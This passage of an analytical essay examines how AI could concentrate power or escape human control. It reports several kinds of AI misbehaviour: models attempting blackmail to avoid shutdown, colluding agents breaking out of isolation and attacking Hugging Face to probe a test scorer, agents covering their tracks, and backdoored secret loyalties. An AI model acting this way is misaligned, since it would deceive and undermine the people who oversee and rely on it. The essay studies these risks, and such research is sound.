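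Testers couldn't find the phrase by trying every possibility, because eight words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can make about 4 × 10^37 phrases. Checking the training records or the model's internal workings would be more promising, although the culprit might control the records. 80,000 Hours says only that secret loyalties may become possible as AI improves. It expects they will be hardest for outsiders to detect if one company's AI is much more sophisticated than everyone else's, since auditors would then have to inspect it with weaker tools.

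With exclusive access, a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, planning or weapons design that nobody else can match. For instance, they could break into an army's AI systems and disable them or take them over. Nobody would need to tamper with a model's loyalties in advance. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, usually for ordinary commercial or safety reasons, so an unreleased model is weak evidence of a plot.

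Different mechanisms suit different leaders because a head of government has the authority to demand loyalty openly, while the leader of an AI company would have to hide it or have far better AI than the government.

### Force, money and information

A small group that gets AI to obey it would still have to turn that obedience into political power. The 80,000 Hours profile describes three ways to do this: seizing institutions by force or trickery, becoming so rich that institutions no longer matter, and interfering with people's ability to understand events.

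In an automated military coup, a small group uses AI forces to take over the government. The group may not need many, since in several past coups, according to the profile, a few battalions succeeded by persuading the other forces not to intervene. The profile also describes a group with so much skilled AI labor that it could talk others into giving up power or quickly build a secret army, though it says this sounds even more like science fiction. Taking over one government wouldn't give anybody control of the world, because no government controls the world today.

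Money could work more slowly. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have a financial reason to please them and less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. A company could also, in theory, outgrow everyone else. Suppose it produces 1% of world output, which no company does today, and doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It starts with 1/99 as much output as everyone else and needs 99 times as much to reach a 99% share, so:

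- its output must grow 99 × 99 = 9,801 times relative to everyone else's;
- each year the ratio grows by a factor of 2 / 1.03, or about 1.94;
- the time needed is ln(9,801) / ln(1.94), or about 14 years.

If the company grew by 30% a year instead, it would take about 39 years. For all that time, the company would have to stay ahead of every rival and avoid having a government tax its growth away, break it up or seize it. 80,000 Hours itself says that many complications make this outcome less likely, and that it would take a very determined and well-coordinated effort. It adds that the leader in AI might be the first to claim resources in space, although it isn't clear that being first would give a lasting advantage there.

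People can resist either route only if they understand what is happening. Companies and governments may keep their AI development secret, and progress may be too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People might come to rely on AI advisers that favor the companies that made them, whether by design or because nobody thought carefully about the training. AI could also lobby each member of Congress with arguments and offers of campaign help tailored to that person. 80,000 Hours considers this third route the least studied and doubts that it would be enough without the other two.

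The profile's fictional example combines all of them. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government responds by putting all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. A few years later, the president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models all run on Apex's architecture and quietly favor Apex. They forecast economic collapse and a Chinese victory if he blocks the merger, and his proposal fails.

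Nobody in the scenario uses physical force, which makes it more believable in some ways than one with a drone army. But it requires that nobody with a comparable, independent model checks the forecast. If a rival developer or a foreign government had such a model, the president could ask for a second opinion.

### Buying protection from the company that poses the threat

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that that second opinion may not be available. Cotra starts from the premise that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Developers already use it to find and repair weaknesses in software because other AI can find the same weaknesses. Auditors may need it to catch AI-run fraud, and police forces may need it to defend against intelligent drones.

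Using AI to defend against AI works as long as the defender's AI is roughly as good as the attacker's. When Cotra wrote in June 2026, the leading companies were within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability. All other AI might then be useless against the leader's, and the police and the army would have to buy protection from the company they most needed protection from, as in Cotra's example of a world that has to rely on Claude to protect itself from Claude.

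If the company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect employ double agents throughout its security services. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra calls this second possibility plausible, depending on how fast AI improves. It would also depend on things that software can't provide quickly, such as factories and test sites, which are hard to hide from a government.

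She proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

Cotra's argument is strongest for defenses that consist of software. A government that can't match a company's hackers can still send police officers to switch off the company's data centers, if it acts before it comes to depend on them. One reader of her essay expected the government to step in, and thought partial or full nationalization was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. This didn't reassure the reader, because the executive branch might then decide what values the most capable AI had.

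### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), was published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026 and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that depend on the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. That figure presumably leaves out alliances with a head of government, since it is explained by a company's need to get past its own government.

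The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The overall chance of events taking this course is 23% multiplied by the probability that both conditions hold. For example, somebody who gives superintelligence this century a 70% chance, and solved alignment a 60% chance if it arrives, would get 0.23 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%. This result omits any cases in which a few people take control with weaker or less reliable AI.

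The estimate also covers a much longer period and a much more extreme outcome than the 2023 OpenAI statement. A company could have a corporation-scale AI system in 2033, and its owners could avoid effective supervision for years, without 25 people controlling the future. Rule by a committee of 30 wouldn't count either, though it would be almost the same for most people. The 23% therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a corporation-scale AI system would be.

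nonplus arrived at the numbers by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and warns that the ranges are wide. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose mistakes in the reasoning, but it doesn't add data. Suppose that a route to power has four steps and that each has a 50% chance of succeeding if the previous ones have. The whole route then has a chance of about 6%. With 40% for each step it falls to under 3%, and with 60% it rises to 13%. Few people could say which of these inputs is right for something that has never happened.

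*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar objection to forecasts of human extinction, though not to quantitative forecasts in general. It argues that no validated model or method produces the extinction forecasts, and that policymakers may give them more weight than a guess deserves. It also argues that a government that imposes burdens on people because of a probability owes them an explanation of it. The objection applies equally to the 23%, which deserves little weight as a number.

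The reasons for ranking one route above another are easier to assess. Most of the risk in nonplus's estimates involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. If a company acts alone, its own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly considers a private company less likely than a government project or an international consortium to become a de facto world government, because the company's government begins with far more hard power and can monitor it. Forethought published both, so they shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

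The reasoning is sound as long as the government can watch a company and stop it. Cotra describes what might happen once it no longer can. An alliance between a head of government and a company also removes this check, because the politician brings legal authority and an army, the company brings the AI, and each loses its reason to restrain the other. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, see the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how such risks will appear. The public dispute does suggest, however, that the two sides were not working together.

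Much of the public worry is nevertheless about company leaders. In December 2026 Bill Gates told The Economist that history would be "stunned" by the power of executives such as Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’*. He wanted governments to step in because he thought individual companies could no longer moderate the technology. If heads of government are the greater danger, his remedy could make matters worse unless somebody also watches the government. 80,000 Hours makes the general point that oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

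Amodei has said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. In a September 2026 CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said he preferred some form of joint oversight by several democratically elected governments, which he expected to take years. The article objects that the public never got to vote on whether to build such AI, and that the companies decide what to do with any public advice they collect. These objections apply even if every AI executive has good intentions.

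### Would people let it happen?

Presidents, generals, billionaires and rival AI companies would all lose if somebody else took control, and they have lawyers, money and soldiers to defend themselves. 80,000 Hours accepts this as a good reason for hope. But resistance depends on whether people notice the threat in time and trust one another enough to act together. If each expects another to seize power, some may try to seize it first.

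Sceptics can also point out that, as the same profile acknowledges, democracies rarely turn into dictatorships and mature ones almost never have coups. This is strong evidence about countries with human armies. An officer deciding whether to join a coup has to guess what other officers will do, because losing may mean prison or death. In a mature democracy nearly everyone expects a coup to fail, so hardly anyone joins, and it fails. Automated forces wouldn't make that calculation. The historical record is therefore a good guide to the next few years, but a much poorer one once AI controls a decisive part of the armed forces.

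Armies could prevent this by building weapons that require orders from several people, or by keeping enough human units to defeat the automated ones. 80,000 Hours expects militaries to be cautious but fears that competition between great powers could rush them. A coup would probably require several failures at once, in design, testing and supervision, which makes it less likely than a description of any single failure suggests. The record is less relevant to Hadshar's slower scenario, in which nobody stages a coup. But voters in that scenario keep the legal power to vote out the oligarchs' allies, and it is hard to predict whether they would stop using it.

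Giving many people access to powerful AI is the obvious way to prevent concentrated control, but it has dangers too. If a model can help design a biological weapon, then the more people who have it, the more likely it is that one of them is willing to commit murder. Competition can also tempt developers to neglect safety, and Cotra warns that keeping several companies evenly matched would leave them less time to make sure their AI was under control. A monopoly would remove those competitive pressures, although developers might be extremely reckless in trying to become the monopolist.

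Ball therefore wants power to be balanced rather than spread as thinly as possible. He thinks a world would be badly balanced if any malicious person could easily harm millions, or if one or a few companies controlled the economy. He reads the American founders as trying to set power against power, and he wants the same for AI. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. Those bodies could then check the leading company's claims without everyone getting access to a dangerous model, though people would still have to agree on which bodies to trust.

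80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that the few would rule well, but doesn't find it very convincing. AI might create so much wealth that they could give everyone a comfortable life at almost no cost to themselves, and rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to torture dissidents. But people willing to seize power are probably worse than average in other ways, and power may corrupt even those who aren't. Under the Khmer Rouge, a small group ruled without any check, and the regime killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years.

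Vietnam's invasion eventually rid Cambodians of the Khmer Rouge, but if one regime ruled the whole world, there would be no other country to invade it. If AI did all the work and all the fighting, a strike would not hurt the regime, and an uprising would have little chance against its forces. A dictator's death has often given a country a chance to change course, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes indefinitely.

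## The view that no one would be in control

A few people can rule through an AI workforce only if the workforce obeys them. Some people expect that it won't, and that AI agents with misaligned goals could gain a corporation's money, contracts and access and use them for their own ends. Others think that obedience will stop mattering. Even if no AI system rebelled, automated firms would do more and more of their business with one another, until human decisions hardly affected what the economy produces.

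### A workforce with a faulty goal

An agent's goals can differ from what anyone intended because they come from many sources. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists its training, its developer's instructions, the user's request and its accumulated memories, and says that no human fully controls or observes the mixture. The agent then pursues a task as it understands it and sets itself smaller goals along the way. With a single assistant, the resulting errors are mostly a nuisance. An assistant that gives slightly too much weight to saving money may book a flight with a terrible connection, and the traveler will complain and pick another flight.

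The same error is more dangerous in the agents that run a corporation, partly because every copy has it. Suppose that a flaw in a model's goals affects only one task in 100,000:

- an assistant that does 20 tasks a day meets such a task about once in 14 years;
- a million agents that each do 20 tasks a day meet 200 of them every day.

Frequent errors are also easier to notice, so the company would have many chances to find the flaw and retrain the model, unless it relied on copies with the same flaw to check the work.

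Companies guard against dishonest employees by dividing responsibility. One person chooses a supplier, another approves the payment and a third checks the accounts, so a thief needs accomplices. If copies of one model do all three jobs and share a faulty goal, each may approve what the others have done even if they haven't conspired. An AI assistant with the same goal could misuse only what its user had given it access to.

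Arbel and colleagues point out that money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, and an AI can't run without computing power. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may therefore have a reason to hold on to its budget and avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues also cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, though only under certain conditions. A corporation's agents would have more to bargain with than an assistant does, because they might control the payroll, the customer records and the supply of medicines to a thousand hospitals, so managers who suspected them would hesitate to switch them off.

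This argument works better for goals that come from training than for those that come from instructions. All the copies share their training, but the sales agents and the accounting agents have different instructions and memories. Arbel and colleagues say that a cluster of agents may have identical goals, competing goals or a mix of the two. A corporation's agents might therefore disagree, as human departments do, which would give people some chance to find out what the agents were doing.

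In the AI 2027 scenario's version of this story, the AI never has to leave the company that made it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) summarizes the plot. A fictional developer called OpenBrain has 300,000 AI researchers working at 60 times human speed, equivalent to 18 million people. Evidence mounts that the AI is pursuing its own goals, but OpenBrain's leaders vote 6 to 4 to keep using it because they fear losing a race with China. The AI then designs a successor to be loyal to it instead of to them. In an alternative ending, the decision-makers pause in time. The scenario is fiction and doesn't show how likely either ending is, but it identifies a moment when people could still have stopped the AI and a reason why they might not.

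### AI that pays its own way

A misaligned workforce that lost its company's support would need its own income. In 2024 METR described a threat model in which AI systems sustain themselves on money they earn or steal. The middle inputs used earlier for OpenAI, with about ten AI workers to each H100 chip, give a rough idea of what this would take on the scale of a corporation. Suppose that an H100 rents for $2 an hour:

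- to work as many hours as Amazon's 1.5 million people, the system needs about 500,000 AI workers running day and night;
- those workers need about 50,000 H100s;
- the rent is 50,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours, or about $880 million a year.

That isn't much money for a giant company, and AI workers good enough to do a giant company's work could presumably earn it. Finding the chips would be harder. Few suppliers can rent out 50,000 chips at once, and they would want to know who the customer was. A government that found out could order them to cut the customer off. A group of 1,000 AI workers would need only about 100 chips and $1.75 million a year, so it could hide far more easily, but it would be far smaller than a large corporation. As it grew, it would become easier to find, unless it had human partners who could rent chips under their own names.

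### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents acting together without permission broke into Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to isolate them from one another. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running at the same time, and started an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

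The agents organized themselves to a surprising extent. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, though with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the group. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions.

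An automated firm would need several of these abilities, such as dividing up and delegating work without a human manager. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can organize unauthorized joint action, at least for a few days. It also weakens the hope that agents with different tasks will get in one another's way, because these agents had different exercises and still cooperated on what they had in common.

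However, the agents' shared goal was fairly petty. They were trying to get passing scores on a test, and METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked. Much of the effort was also wasted. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

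The agents also did not gain lasting power. They ran on OpenAI's computing power, and activity on the board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the runs had terminated. Lasting power would require agents to do two things not seen in this incident: keep chips and money after their operator had turned against them, and agree on how to use those resources once there was no test to pass.

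The investigation had limits. Three investigators, including Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were so large that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant messages. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions.

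One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. That seems too pessimistic, given how often agents misbehave. The Decoder mentions a report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes covering their tracks. METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether a particular part of their training caused the behavior. If the cause was one badly chosen reward, a developer could remove it, but a corporation-scale AI system would be much harder to trust if any sufficiently persistent agent tends to behave this way.

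### The production web

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke the rules, but the second story could happen without anyone breaking them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch told it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that advises managers, and it works so well that the managers let it direct their staff. Companies that don't do this fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, can make deals fastest with one another. With the help of robot factories, they eventually supply one another with everything they need and form what Critch calls a "production web".

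For a long time people benefit, because the firms sell many cheap goods and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, but courts struggle to identify harm when prices are so low. By the time everyone is sure that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

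Critch wrote several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the firms, and countries with strict rules relax them or decline in importance. Everyone still dies in each version. He thinks competitive pressure to produce would lead to the same result whoever took each step, and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't save anybody if its competitors carried on. The versions illustrate his idea but don't test it independently, because Critch chose each ending.

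Grey and Segerie retold the story in 2025 and began with machines that already exist, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. In their version, an automated steelmaker asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. Suppliers run by software reply in seconds, while those run by people take hours, and within months the steelmaker buys only from suppliers run by software. The law requires AI systems to write out their reasoning, but they produce far more than anyone can follow. When a government insists on human approval, firms prepare to leave for countries that want their tax revenue, which is especially attractive because these firms don't need schools or hospitals.

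The iron ore example is less convincing than it looks, because a delay of a few hours matters much less to a steelmaker whose ore may spend weeks on a ship than to a stock trader. Competition would probably push people out of some industries long before others, which would give governments time to see what was happening. But Grey and Segerie expect people to accept the changes because they come one department at a time and mostly make life better.

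Early critics of Critch's story had a more basic objection, which was that it required misaligned AI after all. They argued that an AI chief executive that did what shareholders wanted could automate everything, compete as hard as anyone and still hand over the profits. It would also warn its board if the whole economy was heading for disaster, since disaster is bad for shareholders. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the AI executive at first checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to decide without consulting it, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to slow down too, but they never reach an agreement.

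The disagreement is partly about how much it costs a firm to keep people involved, and paying them is different from waiting for them. Take a firm that reinvests all its profits and grows by 30% a year, and compare it with two others that start at the same size:

- if a rival pays a tenth of its profits to people, it grows by 27% a year, and after ten years the first firm is about 1.3 times as large;
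- if a rival pays out nothing but waits for human approval, and the delays cut its growth to 15%, the first firm is about 3.4 times as large after ten years.

The growth rates are invented, but they suggest that competition is more likely to stop firms from consulting their owners than from paying them. People might then live well on income from companies they no longer directed. Whether that would be safe depends on why the companies kept paying them.

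### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI would not be safe even if each AI did what its operator asked. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without human work and thought. If AI took over the work, these systems could gradually stop serving people. The argument overlaps with Ball's account of a state that no longer needs its citizens, but Ball is concerned about the people who would rule such a state. In the scenario Kulveit and Douglas describe, even the rulers may lose their influence.

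Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. People therefore have a large say in what the economy makes, mostly because they earn wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to other work, but AI might be able to do that other work too. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be little reassurance.

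Proponents of this view distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Suppose consumers' spending triples while the economy grows a hundredfold. Their share of spending would fall from 70% to about 2%, and nearly everything the economy makes would be for somebody or something else. Food and housing could become unaffordable, even in a booming economy, if AI-run firms then outbid people for land and energy.

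The argument about culture is that harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, which ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character with little prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. It also spread largely because people enjoyed talking about it, so it is weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

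On the state, their main addition to Ball's argument concerns the law. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, the law may become so complicated that citizens need an AI to tell them their rights. Politicians would still vote, but they might depend on AI to explain bills and existing law.

A government could tax the automated firms and give everyone an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* implicitly favors something like this. In its 2025 model of gradual loss of control, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, so much of the remedy lies in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem to the state, because citizens who live on government payments depend heavily on a government that doesn't depend on them economically. This is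 a good reason not to rely on payments alone, but it doesn't show that payments would fail in a country where voters could still remove a government that cut the payments.

Owning shares might not protect people either, even though shareholders don't depend on an official's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats had an enormous head start when the industrial revolution began, and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But this example supports relative disempowerment much better than it supports extinction, because many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and the people who displaced them were human and needed the same food and air.

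A published reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticizes the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs more defense than it usually gets, because building AI takes investors, customers, power stations and permits, and people who were losing their jobs could interfere with all of these while they still had votes and money. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, though governments did eventually restrict smoking.

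Kulveit and colleagues don't give a probability of their own, but they quote one from Critch. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. The earlier objection to forecasts of human extinction also applies to this estimate.

They also propose ways to measure the problem, which may be more useful. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. Governments could tax AI revenue or require human oversight of critical decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries that avoided them would gain an advantage. The measurements could also test that expectation. If companies that kept people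 in charge of important decisions held their market share as AI improved, competitive pressure would be weaker than the production web requires.

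## The view that such influence is distant or would stay limited

Most forecasts and warnings so far assume that very capable AI would soon have great influence. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, rejects that assumption. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to change the world profoundly, but over decades and with people still in charge.

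### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model that can plan the takeover of a rival company is capable, but it has no power until somebody gives it money and the authority to sign contracts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes their view as one in which people and organizations keep control, and people spend more and more of their working time directing AI. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model will be more powerful. Kapoor and Narayanan don't assume this, so they look to institutions, incentives and regulation for safety.

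*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up to the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that adoption takes much longer than invention. It describes four stages. Developers improve their models, then turn them into products. Users learn what the products are good for, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Better AI does little to speed up that last stage. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the problems this causes have become obvious.

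Evidence for this view includes low rates of AI use. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. But the guide also reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. In that case, the obstacle was having to choose a model from a menu, and one company removed it in a single release.

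People who think AI's influence is distant or will stay limited have mostly been right about the wider economy so far. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts this half of their argument. By May 2026 American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't make a technology normal, since its effects could still speed up later. The objection is fair, but it makes the view that AI is not normal hard to test, because several more years without large economic effects wouldn't count against it.

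The argument about adoption is strongest for the economy as a whole, where millions of organizations have to change their habits. An AI system as influential as a large corporation needs only one owner. That owner could be an AI developer, whose employees are already keen users, or a new company with no habits to change. The owner would still have to sell to customers who are slower to change, but so do most very large companies today.

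In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They want governments to prepare for this through resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by paying for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals and power grids. They think restricting access to models would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are close behind the best ones. Agents that had escaped from their operator wouldn't have to wait for slow adoption either.

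Even a normal technology can give a few people enormous power. Oil refining was a normal technology, and by about 1880 Standard Oil controlled roughly 90% of US refining. Kapoor and Narayanan list concentration of power among the risks that matter most if their view is right, though they doubt that it threatens human survival.

### Control without solving alignment

The guide claims that people can control AI without first solving the alignment problem, and that controlling it doesn't seem particularly hard. One method is the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires. For example, an agent that books freight can't empty the company's bank account if its spending is capped at $500 a day.

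Kapoor and Narayanan also expect companies to test agents on minor jobs before trusting them with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws or tried to rob the store, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An agent that took its orders so literally would therefore never be put in charge of a corporation.

But gradual promotion is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If an agent completes n representative tests without a serious failure, the tests show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n:

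- after 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000;
- the million agents in the earlier example do 20 million tasks a day;
- at that rate, they would have about 6,000 serious failures a day.

The true rate might be far lower, and spending limits would contain many of the failures. Deception is harder to deal with, because an agent that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every test. Kapoor and Narayanan call this an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to detect deception.

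The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism very well, because OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed. But the agents' dependence on OpenAI's chips is the sort of outside limit that their argument relies on.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle the question. It compares this uncertainty to that over the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is a good argument for more research, but it gives no reason to assume in the meantime that the risk is zero.

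The research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, doesn't worry them much either. They argue that an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. They think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it.

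### Bottlenecks

A large corporation has many assets that software can't copy. Banks have licences, airlines have landing slots, chipmakers have plants that took years to build, and most successful companies have customers who trust them. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI treat it as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions. If AGI doesn't dissolve them, the parts of a business that AI can't speed up will limit the whole business.

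The twentyfold limit worked out earlier for a software company is one case of a general formula. Suppose that a unit of output takes one hour of work, and that AI takes over a share p of that hour and does it instantly. The rest still takes 1 − p hours, so output per hour of human work rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p):

- if AI does 90% of the work, output rises at most 1/0.1 = 10 times;
- if AI does 99%, output rises at most 1/0.01 = 100 times.

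If AI works k times as fast as people instead of instantly, and people have to wait for it, a unit takes (1 − p) + p/k hours. This is Amdahl's law from computer science.

| Share of the work that AI does | Largest gain if AI takes no time | Largest gain if AI takes a tenth as long as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
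| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 9.9 times |

A company might not get close to these limits. The derivation assumes that the people whose work AI takes over can move to the work that remains. If the remaining work needs licensed pharmacists, and the company's pharmacists are already busy, output won't rise until the company can hire more.

On the other hand, the company may find a way around the slow work. Suppose a drug trial takes five years whatever AI does, and one drug in ten succeeds. If AI chose better candidates and two in ten succeeded, the company would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. A company with enough money could also buy what it can't build, such as a licensed bank, if regulators allowed the sale.

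Reorganization can raise the limit further. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of factory electrification. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, and gained little. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, which took decades. This is good evidence that existing companies will be slow to benefit from AI, but weaker evidence that an automated firm would be, because it could be organized around AI from the start.

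In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which fast tasks are a poor substitute for slow ones, which economists call weak links. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but the acceleration makes output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060. They base the model on past automation, so it is less informative about AI that could do nearly every task, including the weak links. In *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that when some tasks are automated, people can spend more time on the others and do them better. This contradicts the assumption that automation leaves the rest of the work unchanged.

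Weak links are a better argument against explosive growth than against the 2023 claim that AI could match one large corporation. Anthropic's value added is about $28 billion a year, and ten times that would probably rank it among the largest companies by output. The actual gain would be smaller, because prices would fall if AI made the work so plentiful. Still, 90% automation might bring an already large company most of the way to that rank. Much of the extra influence could go to whoever owns the bottlenecks, such as chip plants, land and licences.

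### The comparison with corporations

Some sceptics accept that AI could match a corporation and find the comparison reassuring. The usual argument that superhuman AI would be dangerous is that people will build AI that pursues goals because such AI is useful, its goals will probably conflict with ours, and it will be capable enough to get its way. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) applies the same steps to corporations, which pursue goals that don't match humanity's and whose employees can together do things that no individual could. If the argument were sound as it stands, corporations should also be about to ruin the world, which very few people believe.

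Grace grants that corporations seek power and cause problems, but says people can keep the problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". One reader quoted the passage from *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a copy of the post on another forum, and expected that some people would find this almost as frightening as AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had already answered the comparison in his essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. In his view, corporations are better than individuals only at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner, and are otherwise about as good as their best employee. A company the size of Microsoft couldn't have beaten the world champion at Go in 2010, because it could only have found its strongest player and let that person choose the moves. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov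 beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves.

Corporations are also slow and badly coordinated. An outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and since companies consist of people, other people can usually work out what they are doing. A superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses. Grace anticipated this reply and answered that people making the argument about AI should then specify which differences matter, because as usually stated it applies to corporations too. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments* that earlier work had already dealt with her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

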